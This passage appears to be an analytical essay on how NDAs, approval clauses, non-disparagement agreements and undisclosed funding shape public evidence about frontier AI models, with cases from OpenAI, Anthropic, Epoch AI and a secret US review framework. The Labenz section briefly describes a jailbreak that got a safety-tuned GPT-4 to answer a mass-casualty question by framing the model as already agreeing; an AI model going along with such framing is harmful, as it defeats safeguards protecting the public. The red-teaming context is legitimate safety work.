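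OpenAI's mathematics results show some of this selection. Its agents produced about 300 billion tokens across all the problems they attempted that week, about 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes. OpenAI announced solutions to Navier–Stokes and Euler but published no comparable account of what the agents got wrong on the other problems. Such an account isn't needed to judge whether the two theorems are true, but it matters a great deal for estimating how often the model can solve problems this difficult, which is closer to what a government needs to know. Similarly, Representative Garbarino's description of Mythos emptying a bank's accounts cannot count for or against Anthropic until somebody publishes enough detail to repeat the test.

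The claims that held up best came with something outsiders could examine without the company's help, such as a proof or a bug in their own software. Claims about performance were right about the direction of progress but less reliable about its size, especially when the released model differed from the one demonstrated. Claims about originality, or about how a result was produced, held up worst or remain unresolved. This ranking rests on only a few cases, most of them from one company and most in mathematics. There is no equivalent of Lean for the questions a legislator might ask, such as whether a model could help to make a weapon or whether its safeguards will hold next year.

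## What nondisclosure agreements do to expert testimony

Until the public can check a company's private claims, it depends on the outsiders who have seen the evidence. Their contracts determine what they may say, and their audience has usually not read those contracts. An expert who keeps quiet about a new model may have found it unremarkable, or may have found it alarming and promised not to say so. How much readers can learn from her statements or her silence depends a good deal on the contract's exact terms.

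### What the agreement covers

Every NDA must define what is confidential. A narrow definition might cover the design of a model and the exact inputs that defeat its safeguards, leaving the signer free to say whether she thought the safeguards were effective. A broad one covers her conclusions too. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person who found a single prompt that got the model to answer five questions on biological safety. Its NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI still required an NDA when it moved the programme to GPT-5.6.

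Read literally, that clause stops participants from reporting failure as well as success. A biologist who worked on the problem for a month without success could not say so, although her report would reassure people and give an attacker very little help. Participants must stay silent whether or not they broke the safeguards, so their silence is not evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is 1). Readers have to wait for OpenAI to publish the result.

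NDAs commonly exclude information that the signer already had or that later becomes public. Once the company releases the model, an expert who signed one can often repeat her tests on the public version and publish those results. Readers can therefore infer a little more from her silence after the release than from her silence before it, though she may have moved on to other work.

Some agreements are themselves secret. Rachel Freedman, an AI safety researcher, took part in a programme that gave a few researchers access to GPT-4 before its release. In *All of Rachel Freedman's Comments + Replies*, she recalls that nobody advertised the programme and that participants had to sign an NDA about its existence. OpenAI has since released them from the NDA. Freedman thinks there were only five to ten participants, and she admits that she has no proof beyond her word.

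An expert who is allowed to acknowledge an NDA can decline to comment, and readers can take the agreement into account. If she has to keep the NDA secret, readers can't distinguish her from someone who has never seen the model. When she says in an interview that machines are years away from some ability, they can't tell whether she is giving an honest outsider's guess or avoiding any hint of what she saw the week before. A reporter can partly solve this problem by asking whether she has signed an NDA. Someone who hasn't can say no, but someone with a secret NDA has to lie or evade the question. Evasion is only weak evidence of an NDA, because some people refuse to discuss their contracts on principle.

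### How long the silence lasts

An embargo, like the one on guests at the GPT-5 preview, bars testers from speaking until an agreed date, so readers can infer something from their silence only after that date. If ten people tested a model and only two have said anything about it a month after the launch, a reader may reasonably suspect that the others were not very impressed.

An indefinite NDA sets no date after which an expert may speak freely. When OpenAI (2023) invited experts to join its Red Teaming Network, a pool of paid outside testers, it told them that the work was often subject to NDAs or could remain confidential "for an indefinite period". It also said that membership would not prevent them from publishing their own research, and that it had published many earlier findings itself, in blog posts and in the system cards that accompany its models. The public therefore learns about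 some of this work, but OpenAI chooses which findings to release and when.

A company can also release signers from an agreement early, as OpenAI did with Freedman's group. This is welcome, but anyone hoping for it has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

### Ten experts and an approval clause

A clause that requires the company's approval for public statements can mislead readers more than complete silence would. In a hypothetical case, a company shows an unreleased system to ten experts, of whom four are impressed and six are not. All ten want to publish their opinions, but the company approves only the four favourable statements, so the public sees four experts who all agree.

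Suppose a strong system would impress 70% of experts and a weak one 30%, and that a reader initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is strong. Each impressed expert multiplies her odds by 7/3, and each unimpressed one multiplies them by 3/7. If she knew all ten opinions, the likelihood ratio would be

(7/3)⁴ × (3/7)⁶ = (3/7)² ≈ 0.18

and her estimate should fall from 20% to about 4%. If she sees the four statements and assumes that they are the only opinions, the ratio is (7/3)⁴, or about 30, and she goes to 88%. Nobody has told her anything false.

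A more careful reader might know about the approval clause but not how many experts attended. If she thinks four and ten are equally likely, the four statements should raise her estimate only to about 25%. If she knows that ten attended and that all of them wanted to comment, she can infer from the other six experts' silence that they were unimpressed, and reach an estimate of 4%.

Some experts stay silent because they are busy or dislike publicity. If only half of the impressed experts would comment, favourable statements from four experts out of ten suggest that several of the silent ones were impressed too, and the reader's confidence should be about 60%. She therefore needs to know how many people signed, whether the company could block their statements, and how many would normally have spoken. A company could publish the first two facts without revealing anything about the model.

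Approval clauses also affect what people write. An expert who expects a refusal may tone down her criticism before she submits it, or not write it at all, so a company can truthfully report that it has never refused anyone. But criticism that does appear under such a clause deserves extra attention, because the company could have blocked it. METR's note that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol was also useful because it let readers give the unfavourable parts more weight than the favourable ones.

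### OpenAI's departure agreements

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism, whether or not the criticism reveals a secret. The best-known example in AI bound OpenAI's former employees, who had seen much more than any guest at a private briefing. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Willison quotes, described an agreement that forbade them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke it, could lose all their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which for many was probably worth millions of dollars.

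Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after the press reported on the agreements. According to Windows Central, the company said it had never taken away anyone's vested equity and never would. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and was releasing former employees from existing obligations. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, wrote in a leaked memo that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and he took the blame for the delay.

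OpenAI's statement that it had never taken anyone's equity may well be true, but the threat of losing equity could have kept people silent without ever being carried out. The harm the clause did depends on how many people stayed silent because of it.

Suppose half of the people who leave a company have a serious criticism of it, and 60% of those would voice it if they were free to. If a former employee who is free to speak says nothing, the chance that she has a serious criticism falls from 50% to 29%. If a contract forbids everyone who leaves from criticizing the company, the chance stays at 50%. This also disadvantages the company, because the silence of contented former employees no longer reassures anyone. Praise from someone who signed is also weaker evidence than it looks, since she was not allowed to criticize the company.

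Kokotajlo's willingness to risk nearly $2 million is strong evidence that he believed his warning, though not that he was right.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because they protect people who report illegal acts, and much of what the signatories feared was legal.

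A month later The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained about OpenAI to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). They alleged that OpenAI required staff to get its consent before giving information to federal authorities and to waive any SEC reward for tips. They also alleged that the non-disparagement clause made no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures. If the allegations were accurate, the agreements probably broke a federal rule that bars companies from using contracts to stop people from reporting possible violations to the SEC.

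### Labenz and the board member

A company can also enforce silence by withdrawing access, as Nathan Labenz found when he tested GPT-4 in 2022. His start-up, Waymark, was an OpenAI customer and got an early preview of the model that August. Within hours he thought it was a huge advance. He asked to join a safety review, and OpenAI added him to its red team. By his account, the team had about 30 members, only half of them active, and OpenAI gave them little guidance. Labenz spent 80 hours a week testing the model for two months and took no pay.

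OpenAI told the testers not to run benchmarks. In an account published by 80,000 Hours, Labenz says he partly evaded this rule by putting individual benchmark questions to the model by hand. The rule would have left most testers with impressions but no scores to compare with published results.

He grew worried when OpenAI provided a version that was supposed to refuse dangerous requests. It refused a question about how to kill as many people as possible, but answered once he added a few words to make it seem the model had already agreed to help. OpenAI's staff told him they could not reproduce the failure, so he sent them screenshots. He asked whether the company had set any conditions for releasing the model, and what it would do if it could not control the next one. They said they could not tell him. He warned them that he might have to raise the matter with someone more senior, and they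 did not forbid it.

In *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, Nathan Labenz recalls that a few friends in AI safety advised him to approach OpenAI's board. The board member he spoke to had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. A fellow tester then told OpenAI about his conversations. Labenz believes this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build others. OpenAI's staff called him to a video meeting and removed him from the testing programme for talking to people outside the company. The board member wrote to him that she had heard he was guilty of "indiscretions" and that she would handle the matter internally.

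This is one man's account, and he concedes that retelling may have changed his memory of the conversation with the board member. If it is right, the secrecy harmed the people responsible for supervising OpenAI. A board member had a chance to hear from one of the most active testers of the company's most important product, and she stopped dealing with him on the word of the staff whose work he was criticising.

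Labenz did not tell the story publicly until November 2023, after the board had dismissed Sam Altman. In the meantime he discussed OpenAI's products on his podcast. He had come to view the company more favourably because it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model first, and with better safeguards than those he had tested. He also admits that he kept quiet partly because he did not want to help criminals and partly because he "worried about damaging my relationship with OpenAI". He was an independent enthusiast, as he sounded, but his listeners in 2023 could not have allowed for that worry. They did not know that OpenAI had removed him from its red team or that he was leaving out his main criticism.

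He later told OpenAI that keeping testers uninformed was risky because it would radicalise some of them. The company acknowledged that it had learned from the first programme and would do some things differently. Giving testers a named person to contact with concerns would have resolved much of his case without revealing any technical secrets.

### The terms of Project Glasswing

The organisations that received Mythos Preview were also under confidentiality agreements, so in the first weeks of the project readers could infer very little from the fact that none of them had contradicted Anthropic's claims.

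Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, raised a different objection, writing to Anthropic that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent cyber risks, according to Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal. For example, a bank that found a flaw in software that hospitals also used might have needed to tell them at once. Anthropic loosened the terms in May so that partners could share important findings, including with people outside the project. It said the partners themselves had asked for confidentiality at the outset.

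That is quite plausible, since a company that lets an outsider's model search its code does not want its security flaws to become public before it can fix them. But for that, it mainly needs Anthropic and the other partners to keep quiet about those flaws. It does not need a contract that restricts what it may say about them itself. The partners' wishes therefore explain only some of the secrecy, and a clause that stops a partner from publicly assessing Mythos Preview protects Anthropic much more than it protects the partner.

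In the same month, OpenAI's Daybreak programme let anyone request a scan of their code by filling in a short form. This suggests that such a project could be run without strict secrecy, but it does not prove that Anthropic could have been equally open in April, because OpenAI's model may have been less dangerous.

### The unpublished rules for government review

Secrecy also affects what the public can learn from an official review. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI developers to submit their most advanced models to the government before release. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) explains that submission would be voluntary, up to 30 days before developers gave the models to "trusted partners", and that agencies would develop classified tests. By late July the White House had sent the leading developers a draft framework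 for these reviews and was collecting their comments (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the public had seen no draft.

On 4 August officials briefed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies on the framework, and told them that the government would not publish it. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor reports a concern within the industry that companies left out of the briefing might not volunteer because they knew too little about the scheme.

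The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless an exemption applies, and sued on 1 September. It argues that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and which customers could have them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The White House answered that parts of the process had to stay secret. A spokesperson told reporters that the other parts being unclassified "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (TechRadar, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*).

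The Information reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's refusal letter of 30 October. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but it works from a document that Protect Democracy has posted. The government had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld them all, citing national security, confidential business information and the privacy of official deliberations, among other grounds. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on those grounds by 6 November.

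In FOIA cases the government usually has to describe each record it withholds, so even a complete refusal can be informative. The list in this case shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July, and that 28 of the other records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have a model before its release. The last record is a draft executive order, which the government cites as its only document on the legal authority for the scheme. A reader can conclude that the government helped decide who got early access and that it had written down very little about the rules, or at least found very little in its search. Few private NDAs require a company to produce such a list.

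The list leaves out what a developer must do to pass the review. If a company announces that the government has reviewed its model, readers cannot tell whether officials ran demanding tests for a month or only read a summary. If dangerous models pass almost as often as safe ones, readers learn almost nothing from a pass. Keeping the test questions classified may be sensible, but the government could still publish the pass rate, the length of the review and the kinds of risk it covers.

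### Laws that override an NDA

US law already limits what a confidentiality agreement can prohibit. SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible violation of securities law to the Commission's staff, including by using a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to both private and listed companies and protects outsiders as well as employees. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to pay $18 million after the SEC found that the firm had asked clients to sign releases that kept them from contacting the Commission on their own initiative.

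An outside tester could use this rule if, for example, a company told investors that its safeguards worked and she had seen them fail, but not merely because a model was dangerous. The other main laws differ in whom they cover and what those people may report.

| Law | Who may speak | About what, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone | Possible breaches of securities law, to the SEC |
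| US Defend Trade Secrets Act | Anyone | Suspected crimes and other breaches of law, in confidence, to officials or a lawyer |
| California's SB 53 | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Catastrophic danger or breaches of the act, to state or federal authorities or to suitable colleagues |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law and failures to deal with specific dangers |
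| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, volunteers and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act, to the employer, the authorities or sometimes the public |

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to addressing the concerns in the 2024 open letter because it protects warnings about dangers even when they are legal. But the danger must be catastrophic, defined as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The act also doesn't cover outside testers. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered contractors and even unpaid advisers who worked on such risks.

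The federal bill would fill some of this gap. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026. It was still pending in early November. A paid red-teamer would probably count as an independent contractor under the bill, but a legislator or a mathematician who watched a demonstration for an afternoon probably would not.

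The Constitution prevents anyone from suing members of Congress for what they say in a legislative debate. An NDA would therefore be hard to enforce against a senator who revealed an AI company's evidence on the Senate floor, though the company would be unlikely to invite that senator to another briefing. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this immunity to read from the Pentagon Papers, which Ellsberg had leaked.

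Most whistleblower laws protect people from being fired or held liable, but an outsider mainly stands to lose future invitations. Retaliation is also hard to prove, even for employees. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. They argue that almost nobody in her position could disprove OpenAI's statement that the two were unrelated.

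Whistleblower laws do little to improve public testimony. Most of the reports they permit go to officials in confidence, so an expert who has warned a regulator may still have to say nothing to the press. The public therefore can't infer from her silence that she isn't seriously alarmed. The EU's whistleblower directive also protects public disclosure in some cases, such as when the public is in imminent danger or the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report.

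### Regulation FD

Securities law can also give a company a reason to ask for an NDA. The SEC adopted Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", in 2000 to stop companies from giving important news to favoured investors first. The rule covers information that investors would consider important. If a company subject to the rule deliberately shares such information with a stockbroker, a fund manager or a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, the company must tell the public at the same time. If it discloses the information by accident, it must publish it promptly, normally within 24 hours.

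The rule exempts people who expressly agree to keep the information confidential. A company may therefore show a fund manager an unreleased model that could transform its revenue, if she first agrees not to disclose what she sees. She would then risk breaking insider trading law if she traded shares because of what she saw.

Regulation FD applies to companies that file regular reports with the SEC, which include nearly all American companies listed on a US exchange. Anthropic became one of them on 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on Nasdaq at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) calls it the first publicly traded frontier AI company, but the rule already applied to Google's parent, Alphabet, and to Meta, which build frontier models alongside their other businesses. SpaceX, which makes the Grok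 models, had listed in June, while OpenAI had not yet listed.

The rule covers people who trade or advise on securities, not scientists, journalists or officials, so most private briefings on AI fall outside it. Anthropic may be a partial exception, because Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were launch partners in Project Glasswing and, according to The Korea Times, bought Anthropic shares in a private placement. If Anthropic could foresee that one of them would trade on what it learned from an unreleased model, Anthropic would have to get a promise of confidentiality or announce the information publicly. An NDA between a listed developer and an investor is therefore routine, and is not a sign that the developer has something remarkable to hide.

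### Which clauses the defence justifies

Companies defend NDAs on three grounds: trade secrets, security and candour. All of them are reasonable, but each supports only some of the clauses.

If a developer shows a visitor how it trains its models and she tells a rival, the developer could lose an advantage it spent heavily to gain. That risk justifies asking her to promise not to reveal the method while it remains secret. It may also justify letting the company check her report for technical details before publication, provided the company has a short deadline and must give reasons for any objection. It does not justify letting the company veto her conclusion that a model is unsafe or unimpressive, because that conclusion would hardly help a rival build anything.

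Security justifies keeping experts silent temporarily about unpatched flaws, and for much longer about a prompt that makes a model explain how to build a biological weapon. It does not justify hiding how many people looked for such a prompt or how many found one. Security can occasionally justify hiding the nondisclosure agreement itself while the model's existence is secret, as GPT-4's was in 2022, but only until the company announces the model.

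Employees speak more candidly if they do not expect to read their words in a newspaper. A rule against quoting people by name, which many private meetings use, would usually be enough to protect that candour. A non-disparagement clause is much harder to defend on these grounds, since it protects the host by making the visitor less candid.

Defenders of strict NDAs can answer that companies would invite fewer outsiders if the terms were looser, and that restricted testimony is better than none. This is often true for the company and its guests. Labenz's reports gave OpenAI information it could use, regardless of what the public heard. For readers, it depends on what the NDA forbids. In the example of the ten experts, a reader who had never heard of the session would have kept her estimate at 20%. The full record would have moved it to 4%, but the four approved statements moved it to 88%, so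 she would have been better off if the session had never happened. The company could have prevented this without revealing any technical secrets by letting all ten experts say whether they were impressed.

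## What recruited advisers and allies should disclose

An expert who is free to say what she likes can still mislead people by not disclosing that a company paid her, gave her a title or showed her something it kept from her critics. Each of these ties is a conflict of interest if it could bias her judgement or appear to. Sometimes the experts themselves do not know about the tie, as with many of the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath.

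### FrontierMath and its authors

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming the company that had paid for it. It first acknowledged OpenAI's support on 20 December, the day OpenAI presented o3. A month later, after a contractor complained in an online forum, Epoch explained the rest of the deal in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the questions and solutions, except for a "holdout" set of 50 for which it would get only the questions. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

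The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it shortly before OpenAI presented o3. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. But in a fuller statement, Epoch acknowledged that many of the mathematicians did not know an AI company was the sponsor, and that the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling them.

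More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. According to the contractor's post, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, they signed nondisclosure agreements covering the problems, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work. OpenAI had a copy of the questions, even though the mathematicians had promised to keep them from AI companies.

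A fact matters to someone's consent if knowing it might reasonably have changed her decision. A mathematician might not want to help a company improve its models, or might accept a lower fee from a nonprofit than from OpenAI. AI News reports that Carina Hong, a doctoral student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they would have reconsidered if they had known about OpenAI's privileged access. This is second-hand and covers at most a tenth of the contributors, so it does not show that most of them would have refused. But Epoch and OpenAI took the decision away from all the contributors who did not know about the access, including those who would have agreed.

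The contributors' reputations also made the test more credible. Viewers of the o3 presentation saw a high score on problems that independent mathematicians had written, which is more impressive than one on a company's own test. Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support that day but did not yet explain who owned the problems or who could see the solutions.

The secrecy made people suspect that OpenAI had trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said the company had verbally promised not to. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, thought the score was genuine and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie, but he could not vouch for it. Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, called this naive in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. He argued that in a race to dominate a market, a lie only has to be believed until the liar is ahead. He also thought the holdout set was a sham, because anyone who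 has the questions can pay mathematicians to solve them.

Romer was right that withholding only the solutions is weak protection, though hiring people to solve 50 very hard problems would create many witnesses. He also predicted that Epoch would never get to test o3 independently, but it ran an independent test the following April. The released o3 scored 10%, and a model that had memorised the answers should have scored higher. This is some evidence against cheating, although the December version was a different model. The secrecy clearly wronged the contributors, but nobody has shown that it corrupted the score.

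Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work. Its disclosure has since improved a good deal. Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* discloses that OpenAI commissioned Tier 4, the hardest set of problems, and that 20 of the 50 problems are in a private holdout. The results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, states that OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch alone owns a newer collection of unsolved problems, released in July 2026. It sells the programs that check the answers to anyone, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* lists OpenAI as the only buyer at launch.

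Epoch AI's *Our Funding* gives the size of most large donations, including one of $22.7 million in October 2026, but not the value of its contracts with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It may also leave out contracts under $30,000. Readers can see that Epoch works for the companies whose models it tests, but not how much it would lose in income if one of them ended its contract.

### Board seats and advisory councils

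Paul Christiano, who invented much of the method that companies use to train chatbots from human feedback, led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Freedom Bunker. He remained a senior adviser to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US government that evaluates frontier models.

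The OpenAI Foundation disclosed both jobs in its announcement. A footnote adds that as a government adviser Christiano will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all evaluations of models. Without the second recusal, an OpenAI director could help the government judge OpenAI's rivals. The footnote doesn't make clear whether he would also recuse himself from general work that affects OpenAI, such as advising on a testing standard that every company had to meet.

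News reports made these details unclear. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said he was on the boards of both the Foundation and the company, and described his government job in the past tense. According to the Foundation, he is only a non-voting observer on the company's board and still advises the government. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported complaints that AI companies hire officials to influence regulation. That is a reasonable worry about a former official, but holding both jobs at once creates a more immediate conflict, which readers of either report could have missed.

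*OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of OpenAI, points out that the company had agreed with California's attorney general to add a director to the Foundation's board who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano joined about six weeks before the deadline and became the second such director out of 11. The site presents the timing as public relations. OpenAI deserves less credit for an appointment it had to make, but it did choose someone who was willing to tell an audience in Toronto two months later that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

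Unlike directors, members of a company's advisory council may have no vote and no legal duties, so their names can reassure the public even if the company ignores everything they recommend. To judge how much a council matters, readers need to know whether its members see unreleased systems, whether the company has to respond to their advice, and whether they are allowed to publish their disagreements.

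In 2022, a majority of the outside ethics board of Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, voted against a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, Axon announced plans to develop such drones to stop school shootings, and nine board members resigned and published their reasons. If a confidentiality agreement had kept them quiet, Axon could have continued to cite its ethics board as a safeguard.

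### Early access and funded coalitions

Someone who receives access without payment still has a tie to the company. The US Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guides, revised in 2023, list early access to a product, alongside money and free goods, among the connections an endorser may have to disclose. A writer who gets a model two weeks before her competitors can publish on the day interest is highest, and she will probably want to be invited again.

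Disclosing such ties takes little space. Willison covered the main terms of his GPT-5 preview in little more than a hundred words.

OpenAI's part in a child-safety campaign in California was much harder for its allies to see. On 9 January 2026, OpenAI and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, which had previously backed rival ballot measures, announced that they would jointly support the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a measure on children's use of AI (Common Sense Media, 2026). The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked other child-safety organisations for support.

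The San Francisco Standard reported on 1 April that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that several people involved had not known of its role. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* relays the report and adds that the coalition did not mention OpenAI in its messages to potential supporters or on its website. An anonymous nonprofit leader told the Standard it was "a very grimy feeling". OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment. Futurism's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that at least two organisations withdrew.

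The claim that members did not know about OpenAI depends on the Standard's interviews, which later coverage mostly repeats. The tie itself is confirmed by OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which the company filed with the state in January and in which the coalition's registered name includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI". The funding was therefore not strictly secret, but a busy charity director who gets an email about protecting children is unlikely to search the state's campaign filings before answering. Even a news report could mislead her. In the words of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*, NBC Bay Area described OpenAI as "joining forces with" the coalition, as though the coalition had existed independently.

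The sponsor's identity mattered to some of the people it approached. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, refused to join after he discovered OpenAI's involvement, because he did not want the company to write its own rules on how it deals with children. Others might have signed anyway, since a company's funding does not make a good policy worse. But a legislator who read the list of supporters and assumed the group had formed without industry money would still have been misled.

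OpenAI has since supported work on the same subject openly, announcing $2 million in November for a scientific network studying AI and children. The research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety*.

### When secrecy needs a justification

*Secrets* (1982), by the philosopher Sissela Bok (not Ellsberg's memoir of the same title), considers when people may keep secrets. Bok treats lying as wrong unless the liar has a good excuse, but she makes no such presumption against secrecy, because people need some of it to protect their privacy, plans and property. She presumes that everyone has an equal claim to secrecy, and that individuals should have some control over what others learn about their personal lives.

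Bok thinks that the more power people have over others, the stronger their reasons for secrecy must be, and that they should be able to defend those reasons in public. Secrecy lets powerful people avoid criticism, and it also damages their judgement, because others cannot correct mistakes they do not know about.

By this standard, a mathematician can keep an unfinished proof to herself without explaining why, and a company needs only an ordinary commercial reason to hide an unfinished product. The company needs a much better reason to use hidden evidence to influence a law, or hidden money to gather supporters. It can often defend its rule for keeping secrets without revealing the secrets themselves. Anthropic did this when it publicly explained why it would not describe unpatched software flaws.

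The mathematicians who worked on FrontierMath could have been told in confidence that OpenAI was the sponsor, since they had already signed NDAs and could have signed one covering this too. OpenAI might have argued that it did not want rivals to learn how much it was investing in mathematics. That is a legitimate reason for not announcing the deal in a press release, but a poor one for not telling the mathematicians.

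### What a company owes the people it recruits

Before outsiders agree to anything, a company should tell them who is paying, who will own and see their work, and how the company will use their names. Someone who finds out afterwards can complain or resign, but cannot take back the work. The terms should also be in writing. Tristan Buckmaster and OpenAI still disagree about what the company offered him in a few private calls.

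Epoch could have told contributors at the start that an AI company would own the problems and see the solutions, and named the company once they had finished. Its contract already allowed it to mention an unnamed AI company as the sponsor. Anyone who objected to working for any AI company could then have declined. There is a respectable argument for withholding the name during the work, because a mathematician who does not know which company is paying cannot write problems to suit its models, just as a doctor in a blinded trial cannot favour patients who received the new drug.

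### What the outsider owes the public

An outsider's duty to disclose depends on how much she asks others to rely on her. A scientist who attends a private demonstration and never comments on the subject owes the public very little. If she writes an article about how close AI is to replacing scientists, readers will rely on her judgement and should know about the demonstration, even if she doesn't mention the company. A legislator owes more than a scientist, because she votes on other people's behalf and they cannot choose to ignore her.

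She also has a duty not to let the company overstate her endorsement. If she checked one proof and the company cites her as an expert who has "reviewed the system", she should correct the claim publicly. If her contract forbids such corrections, the company can keep using her name to promote the system and she cannot withdraw it.

### What a company owes people it leaves out

Companies have no general duty to show their systems to everyone who asks, but they do owe something to people who are put at a disadvantage when a company uses private evidence or hidden support in a public dispute. Other AI developers were ranked alongside OpenAI on FrontierMath, although only OpenAI had the questions in advance. Romer compares this to a mathematics test that one rich pupil sees early. The opponents of the California measure faced a coalition that looked more independent than it was.

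If a company shows legislators evidence in support of a bill, it should let the bill's opponents examine the same evidence. When the evidence is too dangerous to hand out, the opponents could nominate someone to examine it under the same security rules as the company's own guests. Fairness requires the company to offer critics this access only if it has relied on the evidence, not merely because they are curious.

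A company may fear that a hostile critic will leak its secrets or misrepresent what she saw. She poses no greater risk of leaks than a friendly guest if both are under the same contract and security checks. Misrepresentation is a real risk, but the company can answer a misleading account in public, while an excluded critic cannot answer evidence she has never seen. If they had to brief critics too, some companies would show legislators less, and legislators would miss some useful warnings. That would be a serious loss when the danger is urgent, so in an emergency the company should brief legislators first and critics soon after.

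### Whether disclosure makes advice more honest

Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse, even though it seems like an obvious remedy. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), students guessed the value of coins in jars that they saw briefly from a distance. Before each guess, they received a suggestion from an adviser who could study the jar up close.

Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Those who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guessers did not know about this incentive, and about $24 if it was disclosed. The average guesses in the three groups were about $14, $17 and $18, in that order. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more heavily, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They earned less than the guessers who were not told, and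 their advisers earned more.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers may exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest. They may feel entitled to do so because they have warned the listener, or they may be trying to offset how much they expect the listener to discount their advice. An AI expert who has declared her consulting fee could feel freer to praise the company that paid it.

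The experiment leaves out some conditions that make disclosure useful. The advisers were strangers giving anonymous advice about coins, and they had no reputation to lose and could not refuse the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that conflicted with the interests of the person they advised. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to avoid it, and so gave better advice. If that applies to AI, the main benefit of disclosure rules may be that experts turn down payments they would be embarrassed to declare.

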